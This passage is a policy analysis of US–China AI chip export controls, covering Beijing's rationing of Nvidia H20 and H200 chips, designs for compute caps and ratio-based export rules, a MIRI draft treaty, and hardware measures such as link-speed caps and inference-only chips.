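After Washington agreed to license the H20 again in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Beijing could already steer buyers through energy-efficiency rules from 2024, which Rhodium Group notes technically barred new H20 installations, though the government had not necessarily enforced them.

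The H200 met similar resistance. In May 2026, five months after Trump approved H200 sales to China, Nvidia still had no revenue from them. Beijing relented a little in July. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, says this was less than half of what the companies had requested. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite earlier reports of orders for more than two million.

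Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips by mid-August. Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each (other reports put the limit at 75,000). To support domestic chipmakers, Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the chips outside mainland China, though they could ship them to Hong Kong. The roughly 20,000 chips that had arrived equal about 2% of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output.

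### Self-sufficiency, protection or bargaining

Beijing might be turning away US chips because China no longer needs them. Huawei has encouraged this impression, with its chairman Eric Xu saying in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, in Russian). Some analysts expect Chinese designers to supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

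Market share is poor evidence of self-sufficiency. If Beijing keeps Nvidia out, Chinese designers could hold 90% of the market even if customers got only half the chips they wanted. Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Soaring demand was also one reason Beijing let in some H200s. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in a year, its capital spending rose 60%, and it warned that the remote-access rule could affect its data centre plans abroad (Chan (2026), *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). China may become self-sufficient later, but it is clearly short of compute now.

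A desire to protect Huawei and its Chinese rivals better explains the restrictions. The Straits Times reported that officials worried a flood of American processors would hold back the domestic industry, and that they also cited cybersecurity. The terms of the July permission fit this motive. Companies could use the H200s only for training and had to run their finished models on Chinese chips, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026), a Korean article based on reporting by The Information. Beijing was letting in American chips where Huawei's were weakest and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

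Beijing could also be acting uninterested to get better terms. Burnham (2025) argued in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* that China was gaining leverage from the H200 decision without even wanting the chips. The apparent request in Shenzhen for something better than the H200 would fit a bargaining strategy.

If bargaining were the main motive, though, Beijing would probably have held out until it got something. It began admitting H200s in July without any announced American concession. By then its companies had been short of chips for months, which is a lot of harm to accept for a negotiating pose. Protecting domestic chipmakers best explains the rules on who may buy H200s and for what uses, while bargaining may explain why Beijing shows so little enthusiasm in public.

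This makes finished chips worth less in a compute deal than their computing power suggests. If Washington released 600,000 H200s and Beijing admitted only 200,000, the imports would add computing power equal to 23% of Huawei's 2026 output, as Epoch estimates it, rather than 68%. Beijing would probably be less resistant to relief that helps Huawei make its own chips, such as access to memory. It might also be less resistant to rented compute, because it already wants Chinese companies to keep their American hardware outside the mainland. It threatened countermeasures over the loss of remote access even while it was keeping out most H200s.

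The July permission also shows a difficulty with the trade. Beijing apparently values American chips most for training, which a training cap would restrict.

### Whether selling chips slows self-sufficiency

Lutnick and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both expected chip sales to keep China dependent on American technology. If they were right, Huawei would lose revenue and experience it could use to improve.

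Rhodium gave two reasons in 2025 to doubt this. Chinese companies had faced three years of American restrictions and would keep investing in alternatives in case the supply stopped again. Washington would also reward Chinese progress if it allowed exports of better chips whenever Chinese chips improved, an approach Rhodium calls a "sliding scale". Beijing could then support Huawei partly to force the next round of relief.

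The second objection applies to Phillips-Robins and Tan's proposal. They would let American companies sell chips that match the best ones widely available from Chinese manufacturers, in quantities limited to preserve an American lead of perhaps eight or nine to one. Huawei could not gain access to better imports with a prototype that China could not make in commercial quantities, but real progress would still allow better imports. The limit on quantity partly answers the objection, since better chips would not necessarily mean more compute.

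Nobody has properly tested the claim that chip sales slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency, because Beijing has kept sales small. Huawei grew in 2026, but too few H200s reached the mainland for that growth to show that exports don't slow it. By rationing the chips, Beijing has shown that it can cancel much of the intended effect, since exports can keep China dependent only if Beijing lets them in.

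The argument is stronger for Huawei's software, which improves with feedback from developers, and DeepSeek is likely to provide more of that feedback. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority, and he expected Huawei to start delivering suitable ones as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. A reliable supply of Nvidia chips might have made this work less urgent, but a company that expected the supply to be cut off would probably have started anyway.

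### Whether denial speeds it up

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that US export controls have promoted Chinese self-reliance and a parallel industry outside Western influence, though it grants that they have bought time. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* says the restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Chinese AI chipmakers again turned to domestic suppliers after the November 2026 rule, while people in the industry warned that chip supplies could suffer in the short term.

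David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, argues instead that Chinese chips are falling further behind, largely because of the controls. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and he thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI gives a similar figure and concludes that the controls have made it "harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete.

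The critics are mostly describing China's effort and Feith is describing its results, so both sides can be right. China can invest far more in chips than it would have without the controls and still produce fewer good ones, if it cannot buy the tools and memory it needs. The controls don't explain all of that effort, since Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. Nvidia's rapid improvement also accounts for some of the widening gap.

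Both sides usually underestimate how much the type of control matters. Denying China finished chips sends customers to Huawei, which helps it raise money and improve its software. Denying chipmaking tools and memory restricts what Huawei can make for those customers. The second effect is much larger at present. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, so more customers would do little to increase its output this year. Denying finished chips could do more to speed up China's self-sufficiency after about 2028, when Epoch expects memory to become less of a constraint and the performance of Huawei's chips to matter more.

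If Washington's main aim were to slow Chinese chip production, it would sell or rent out computing power and keep its export controls on chipmaking tools and memory. In 2025, Rhodium expected the Trump administration to do roughly this. Beijing can see the purpose, which gives it another reason to ration American chips and ask for memory instead.

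## Limits on China alone or on both countries

Neither government will sign a deal that leaves it worse off than it expects to be without one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote before the September 2026 summit that an agreement to slow AI requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. China has far less compute than the United States today but expects to have much more in a few years, so a limit that doesn't constrain it this year could later block most of the growth it expects.

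### Three designs compared

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, both stocks grow 64-fold in three years, to 640 and 64, and the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Suppose also that each country's largest training run uses the same share of its compute for three months, so these runs also start at 10 and 1. Chips sold to China are extra production and do not reduce the American stock.

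| Design | US and China today | US and China after three years | What the US gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 and 1 | 640 and 64 | – | – |
| China alone capped at 2 units, with 1 unit of chips delivered now | 10 and 2 | 640 and 2 | Half its relative lead, briefly | Nothing today; 62 of 64 units later |
| The same ceiling of 10 on any training run | Largest runs of 10 and 1 | Largest runs of 10 and 10; total compute still 640 and 64 | Runs 64 times the ceiling | Runs 6.4 times the ceiling |
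| Exports managed to hold a ratio of 8 to 1 | 10 and 1.25 | 640 and 80 | A fifth of its relative lead | Nothing |

With a stock cap on China alone, China doubles its compute to 2 units at once, but it would have reached that level in six months anyway. After that, the cap leaves it further below where it would have been every month. The United States is slightly worse off early on but ends up with 320 times as much compute as China. Beijing would agree only if it cared mostly about the first six months, or if it planned to cheat. A higher cap would be easier for Beijing to accept, but at 64 units it would no longer limit anything. Capping only China's training runs would be milder, since China could use the rest of its compute for other things, but American developers could still train larger models than any Chinese developer was allowed to.

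Under a common ceiling at the current American level, neither country has to cut anything on the first day. The United States has to stop increasing its largest runs immediately, while China can keep increasing its own for about 20 months. After that, the two countries train models with the same amount of compute, but the United States still has ten times as much as China for running models and for small experiments. If negotiators set the ceiling at China's current level instead, the United States would have to shrink its largest runs by 90% at once.

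It would be odd for the United States to offer chips in exchange for a common ceiling, because the ceiling already requires it to give up more than China. One extra unit delivered today would bring China to the ceiling only about a month sooner. Chinese companies would benefit more from using it to run models.

When the United States manages exports to hold a ratio, it sells China a quarter of a unit now and 16 units in total over three years. Both countries' computing power keeps growing, and neither country limits its AI training. China makes no commitments, so it gives up nothing. If Chinese factories produced more chips than expected, the United States could stop selling but could not restore the ratio.

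These results depend on how fast China's compute grows. If it doubled only once a year, China would have 8 units after three years without a deal. The stock cap would then reduce China's compute by 6 units instead of 62, and the common ceiling would not limit China in that time, because its largest run would still be below 10. The ratio rule would let American companies sell China 72 units, nine times what it would have without them. Those sales would offset the weakness in China's chip industry that other US controls are meant to cause.

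### The case for binding China alone

The United States has chips that China cannot get elsewhere in comparable quantity or quality. Washington could argue that these chips are enough to offer in return for Chinese limits, without limiting American companies too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* partly supports this argument. It puts China eight months behind the United States and says that Beijing's AI priorities are driven more by the risk of falling further behind than by the risk of terrorists or criminals using dangerous models. If so, Beijing should be willing to concede more for chips than for American help with safety.

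The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, objects to limits on both countries. It expects American companies to obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, and expects the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies do not comply. A mutual cap would then bind only the United States. The institute thinks China favours AI arms control partly for this reason and partly because China knows it is behind.

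Cheating is at least as much of a problem for a limit on China alone. If China would break a limit that bound both countries, it is unlikely to keep one that bound only itself, and by then it would also have the chips. The United States would lose less than under a broken mutual cap, since its developers would have been free to continue, but it would have eased its export controls and received nothing in return. One of the institute's own examples of cheating is Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. That treaty restricted German forces but not the victors', so it is better evidence against one-sided limits than against mutual ones.

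Beijing's fear of falling behind also makes it less likely to accept a limit on China alone. The more it wants to catch up, the more it will offer for chips, but the less willing it will be to promise never to catch up. In the worked example, the second effect quickly outweighs the first.

### Threatening to throttle China

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in *Lawfare* in October 2026, argue that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should aim for a mutual deal and be ready to threaten to throttle China to get one. In an earlier, more cooperative proposal, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they urged both governments to back a single leading lab.

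A threat like this works by making the alternative to a deal worse. Suppose throttling would slow China's growth in the example from a doubling every six months to a doubling every year. Without a deal, China's largest run would then be 8 while America's was 640, so China would have strong reason to accept a common ceiling of 10. If there were no threat, accepting the ceiling would mean giving up runs of 64, and the choice would be much closer.

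The same threat also makes a limit on China alone look like a smaller sacrifice for China, but still not an attractive one. Even a throttled China would have 8 units without a deal and 2 with one. To make the limit attractive, Washington would have to throttle China so severely that it never reached 2 units, and Rhodium Group's projections for strict enforcement give little reason to expect that.

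Beijing would also have to believe that agreeing to a deal would prevent the throttling. About six weeks after Goldstein and Salib's article, Washington restricted remote access without naming any AI limit that would get the restriction lifted. If Chinese officials conclude that new controls will come whatever they do, the threat gives them reason to build more factories rather than negotiate.

A mutual deal would also require the United States to accept a ceiling on its own AI training. This is much harder to offer than chip export relief because it would affect the companies that are ahead.

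### Why the leader might limit itself

Some American analysts think a limit on the United States would be worth having for its own sake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how countries might reassure each other about powerful AI, argues that the United States should show restraint because doing so benefits the United States. Like Bauschard, it warns that a rival might act before it fell permanently behind, and it adds that a war with a country nearly as strong would be extremely costly even for the winner.

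*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which a US–China deal mostly binds the United States. An American company develops AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows down. The two governments then make a deal, and inspectors concentrate on American data centres because most of the chips are there. China might also receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario is a reminder that China has more reason to want a limit on the United States than the United States has to want one on China.

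Stopping alone would be risky for the leader. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer of them left to draw on as it gets closer. If both countries pause, neither loses ground to the other, both save money, and both face less risk of a catastrophe. Gan finds that they can sustain the pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains.

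The arrangement becomes less stable over time because compute keeps growing during the pause. A country that cheats after two years has far more chips than it had at the start, so it would need only 5.7 months to make up the same gap. With the values Gan chose, the other side needs at least 6.9 months to respond, and voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan's numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what either country can do, but the same problem arises under any ceiling on training that lets chip stocks grow. In the worked example, a run that took the United States three months at the start would take it less than a day and a half after three years.

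Chip relief would make this worse. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The 4.4 months is less than the 6.9 months the other side needs. No sale now under discussion would give China equal compute, but every chip sold moves it in that direction. The more chips China gets in exchange for accepting a ceiling, the harder the ceiling becomes to enforce. A deal could reduce the problem by limiting chip stocks as well as training runs, or by offering China something other than chips it can keep.

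### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text for a common ceiling, a full draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if built with anything like current methods. Scher and colleagues intend the treaty to last until AI is safe to develop, which they say could take decades.

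The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Many existing models were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training could improve them, so the treaty caps additional training of these models at 10²³ operations.

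This ceiling is very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴. The largest American runs that year used over 100 times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the ceiling could produce a model that takes 27 times as many operations today. The treaty therefore bans research that would make training more efficient, which is probably its most controversial provision and would be much harder to verify than chip counts.

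The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to monitoring, but it does not set a fixed cap on each country's chips. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and move them, and would then update their registers at least every 90 days. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. On the report's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden group below the threshold could not easily exceed the ceiling. A council on which the United States and China each have a veto could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to prevent a country from building up enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

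Exports of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, the opposite of the policy the United States has applied to most advanced chips for China. Exports to countries outside the agreement would have a presumption of denial. Chipmaking tools would have no presumption of approval even between members, and the council would have to approve each transfer unanimously. Scher and colleagues are stricter about tools because chips last only a few years, while a country could join the agreement, build a supply chain with imported tools, and then leave.

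China would therefore get much more relief on chips than anyone in Washington has offered it, in exchange for a much stricter limit. But the limit would reduce the relief's value to China. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete the largest permitted run in about a month, and China already has access to the equivalent of millions of H100s, so it would not need more chips to train anything the treaty allowed. Additional chips would be useful only for running existing models, for specialised systems that the treaty exempted, and for work other than AI.

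The draft acknowledges that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but argues that the alternative is a large chance of human extinction. It also acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree. For someone who doesn't share the draft's estimate of the danger, the United States would give up far more than it gets. The case for including China is easier to accept on its own. The draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

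### Holding a ratio through exports

The ratio proposals would require much less of both governments. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would let officials approve chip exports only while total American AI data-centre compute was at least ten times China's. If the ratio fell below 10 to 1, sales would stop until it recovered. Phillips-Robins and Tan favour a slightly looser ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, to leave room for significant sales.

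Both are export rules that the United States could adopt by itself, without China having to promise, disclose or limit anything. They are meant to limit the same quantity as a ratio cap, but they control only the chips that China buys from American companies.

Phillips-Robins and Tan designed their proposal to correct the January 2026 rule. They agree with capping the number of chips but think a cap of half of American sales is too high. They estimate that the rule could allow as many as 2 million H200s. If China started with the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, as ChinaTalk estimated, those sales would cut an American lead of 10 to 1 to about 6 to 1, unless the American stock also grew. They also warn that the lead would shrink further if BIS later applied the same 50% cap to more powerful chips.

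Any such rule depends on an estimate of Chinese compute, which is very uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current ratio of US to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If the ratio is 12 to 1, Moolenaar's rule would let China's stock grow by 20%, and an 8-to-1 target would let it grow by 50%. If the ratio is 9 to 1, Moolenaar's rule would stop all sales, and the 8-to-1 target would allow growth of only about 12%. The choice of estimate would matter more than the choice between the two rules.

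Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to produce an annual estimate. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that the agencies are not set up for this commercial research, and that an error would affect a year of orders for chips that remain in use for several years. They think officials should decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. A government worried mainly about Chinese progress would choose a higher ratio than one worried mainly about losing sales.

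China would also have an incentive to understate how many chips it has, because an export rule based on a ratio would let it buy more if it appeared to have fewer. Beijing could hide domestic production or leave low foreign estimates of smuggling uncorrected, and it would have no duty to let anyone check.

Washington could turn a ratio rule into a deal in which China agrees to stay below a fifth of American compute and the United States agrees to sell it enough chips to reach that level. In the worked example, China could have 128 units after three years instead of 64. If its own production disappointed and it would otherwise have had only 8, it would benefit greatly. If its compute would otherwise have doubled every five months, it would have had about 147, so the cap would leave it slightly worse off. The deal would protect China against slow growth and the United States against fast Chinese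 growth. Since neither knows how well China's factories will do, both could prefer this to no deal. Washington would have to accept a lead of 5 to 1 in the ordinary case, which Moolenaar would reject, as would Phillips-Robins and Tan.

A promised ratio would still make China second, which Goldstein and Salib think it will refuse. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial counterexample. Japan, also a rising power, accepted three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain, in return for a promise that neither would build new fortifications on most of its Pacific islands. But Japan demanded equality in the 1930s, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936, after less than 15 years. A temporary ratio, with a date for renegotiating it, therefore seems more realistic than a permanent one. But both countries' compute would keep growing quickly, so a ratio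 cap would do little for people who want AI to slow down.

### What Trump and Xi said about slowing down

Neither president supported a slowdown in September 2026, when Amodei and other AI executives called for one, but Trump was blunter. On 14 September, he posted on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a *Fortune* article republished by ChinaTechNews. He also phoned Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage, and told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would "stop our progress". On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

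Xi said that day that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development was "always under human control". This was more favourable to regulation than anything Trump said, but Xi did not mention a slower pace, a ceiling on training or a limit on chips. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. George Chen of The Asia Group told *Fortune* that Xi saw AI as a rare chance to change the balance of technological power and did not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

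In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) doubt that Beijing's refusal is permanent. They think it reflects hostility to American containment and could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Some officials are already worried. In the same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a direct threat to the party's control and asked for more government oversight. But China could increase oversight at home and still build as much compute as possible.

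Trump's position may be the harder one to change, because a common ceiling restricts the country in the lead more. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that Americans who expect a slowdown to hand China victory misread what China can do. A president persuaded of that might see less danger in a common ceiling, but also less reason to offer chips in exchange for one. For now, Trump would probably accept a limit on China alone most readily, but that is the limit Beijing is most likely to refuse. An export rule based on a ratio fits his existing policy of selling older chips while keeping a lead, and he could adopt it without asking Xi for anything.

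## Selling chips for running AI models while restricting training

A cap on training would still let China run as many models as its chips allowed. The United States could therefore sell it chips that are good at running models but poor at training them, and keep restricting other chips. Chinese companies could make full use of the chips they bought without breaking the cap, and could serve more customers, while American developers kept their advantage in building new models.

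Of the chips China has bought in large numbers, Nvidia's H20 comes closest to one that is useful for running AI models but not for training them. Washington restricted its sale and then licensed it again. Several American analysts have concluded from the H20's record that the distinction between running and training models is a poor basis for export policy.

### Why the two uses need different hardware

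During training, a chip already has the whole text, so it can process thousands of tokens at once. It can read a parameter from memory once and use it for all of those tokens, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it trains. A large training run also divides the text among thousands of chips, which have to combine their gradients (the calculated adjustments to the model's parameters) after each batch. Every parameter has its own gradient, so without very fast links the chips would sit idle during the exchange.

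Inference has two stages. The chip first reads the user's prompt, which it can process all at once, much as in training. It then writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, it must reread the model's parameters from memory, and a cache of intermediate results for the conversation so far. It does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, usually limits its speed.

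*Ban the H20*, a guest post by Somala for ChinaTalk, estimates that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 30% to 50% in training. Arithmetic speed has also been growing about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold. Somala therefore expects a chip one generation old to deliver 60% to 70% of the newest chip's inference performance, even when it is no longer competitive for training.

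An operator can use more of a chip's arithmetic capacity by serving many conversations together, because the chip then reads the model's parameters once to produce the next token in every conversation. But each conversation needs its own cache, so long conversations fill the memory and limit how many the chip can serve at once.

### The H20 against the H100

*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported within weeks of the October 2023 export rules that Nvidia was about to sell China a chip, the H20, that runs language models more than 20% faster than the H100. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the H20's speed and memory, and Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* lists the H100's.

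| | H20 | H100 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 15% |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 15% |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 119% |
| Most tokens per second in one conversation, 70 GB model | 57 | 48 | 119% |

The TPP figures in the second row use the 16-bit speeds. The 8-bit speeds give nearly the same TPP, because each chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The H100's TPP, the measure used in the US rules, is 6.7 times the H20's.

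Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the limits. Besides the main TPP threshold of 4,800, the 2023 rules covered some chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had 3.2 or more per square millimetre of die area, Export Compliance Daily reported. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a die of about 814 square millimetres, or about 2.9 per square millimetre. BIS wanted to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and none of these tests measured memory bandwidth.

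The last row of the table is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much data 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, which is also the most tokens per second each can write in a single conversation. The 19% difference is close to the 20% that Somala and the Institute for Progress report.

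The H100 regains its lead when it serves many short conversations at once. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in this example. At its 8-bit speed of 296 trillion operations a second, the H20 can therefore produce no more than about 2,100 tokens a second across all its conversations. The H100 matches that total with 44 conversations and can reach about 14,000 tokens a second. With long conversations, memory runs out before processing speed becomes the limit. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for caches and the H100 has only 10. Spreading the model over eight chips would reduce the H20's advantage in cache space from 2.6 times to about 1.2.

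Changes in software can alter which chips are best suited to inference. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compressed the cache by more than 90%, according to Somala. That allows larger batches, which favours chips with fast arithmetic except in very long conversations. A rule that defined an inference chip by the needs of today's models could soon be out of date.

The H20 can still train models despite its slow arithmetic. Its link speed is 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. BIS no longer used link speed to decide which chips to restrict, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it. A company that could afford 6,700 H20s could train roughly as fast as one with 1,000 H100s.

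Chinese companies could afford far more than that. *The H20 Problem*, published in 2025 by the think tank IFP, estimated that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. If one company could link that many chips and run them at 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 15 days.

A separate US rule forbade exports of such chips for use in Chinese "supercomputers", which IFP took to mean more than about 2,700 H20s in one data centre. To comply, the three buyers would have needed around 500 data centres. IFP thought Tencent had probably broken the rule already, because the company's report suggested that it had trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, and doing so on a permitted cluster would have taken at least four months. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that a written export rule is not enough to limit how buyers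 combine their chips.

### Limiting how many chips can work together

A "fixed set" is a technical version of that limit, in which chips communicate at full speed only with an approved group and slowly with everything else (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A group could be large enough to run a big model but too small to train one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties and finds limits on communication between chips in five, while only two would cap a chip's arithmetic rate or precision. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* applies the idea to exports, with easier terms for chips that have such safeguards.

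In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart compare the data transfer needed for training and inference, using groups of 128 H100s and Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group would have to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, each group has to receive only text. Even at 40,000 tokens a second, that is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

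Developers can train with much less communication than that. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a cheater could compress the gradients 100-fold and exchange them a hundredth as often, which would cut the requirement to 13 megabytes a second. They proposed a cap of 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for text but about 100 times too slow for training even with those reductions.

The cap on link speed has to be very low to work. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, based on cost figures in Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee. The H800's links still carried hundreds of gigabytes a second. Ansari notes that BIS later asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second for links outside an approved group. Scher and Thiergart estimate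 that even this is more than 70 times what a determined cheater would need.

A cap of 125 kilobytes a second would also inconvenience honest users. Loading the Llama model into a group would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch on fast links occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheater might use those periods to combine gradients. But the chips would have run about 28,000 ordinary training steps between one period and the next, and the experiments they cite got good results with at most 500 steps between combinations. The cap might also rule out generating images and video, and inspectors would have to check the equipment for hidden radios.

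Limits on group size and arithmetic speed would reinforce each other. At 40% of their top speed, 128 H100s would need almost two years to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, and 128 H20s would need more than 12 years. If groups really could not combine their work, neither group could come close to training a leading model from scratch.

That condition is becoming harder to meet. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Leading models are far larger and produce far more gradients, so this does not defeat a very low cap. But negotiators would have to keep revising the cap, and China would have a strong incentive to improve the methods that get round it.

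Scher and Thiergart rate link caps as highly feasible within one or two years. Ansari rates caps built into the chip as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and external limits on cluster size as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. The ratings differ mostly because Scher and Thiergart have in mind ordinary network equipment watched by inspectors and cameras. Without inspectors, a Chinese buyer could replace the cables. An export sale without access to Chinese data centres would therefore need caps inside the chip, and nobody makes such chips.

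### Chips that can only run models

A chip designer could go further and leave out functions needed for training. To calculate gradients during training, a chip has to work backwards through the model, but some specialised inference chips perform their operations in a fixed order that does not include this step. Scher and Thiergart mention the Sohu chip and products from Groq and Amazon as examples of hardware designed for efficient inference.

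A chip designed for efficient inference may still be able to train models. Someone has already adapted Amazon's Inferentia chip to train one. A capable government could also approximate the operations a chip lacks or move them to other chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium, with a timeline of one to four years, but elsewhere they expect development to take at least two years, and mass production to take longer still. They concede that a chip able to resist a determined state "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible".

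No such product appears to be on its way to China. In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia would sell its language processing units (LPUs) in China by the end of the year. These are inference chips based on Groq's technology. Nvidia said the report was wrong and that it had "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026).

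### Inference inside training

A chip that could run models but not calculate the gradients used to train them could still help with training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program that passes a test. A grading system scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which only requires running the model. Developers also run existing models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions, to train the next model.

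Developers seldom publish how much of their training and research compute goes to inference, but a rough calculation is possible for reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so inference accounts for a quarter of the operations. But chips use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating text than when training, so inference takes a larger share of their time. At Somala's utilization figures of 10% for generation and 40% for training, inference takes 57% of the chip-hours. If the developer learns from only one attempt in four and discards the rest, the share rises to 84%. Large batches would lower these shares, and long attempts would raise them.

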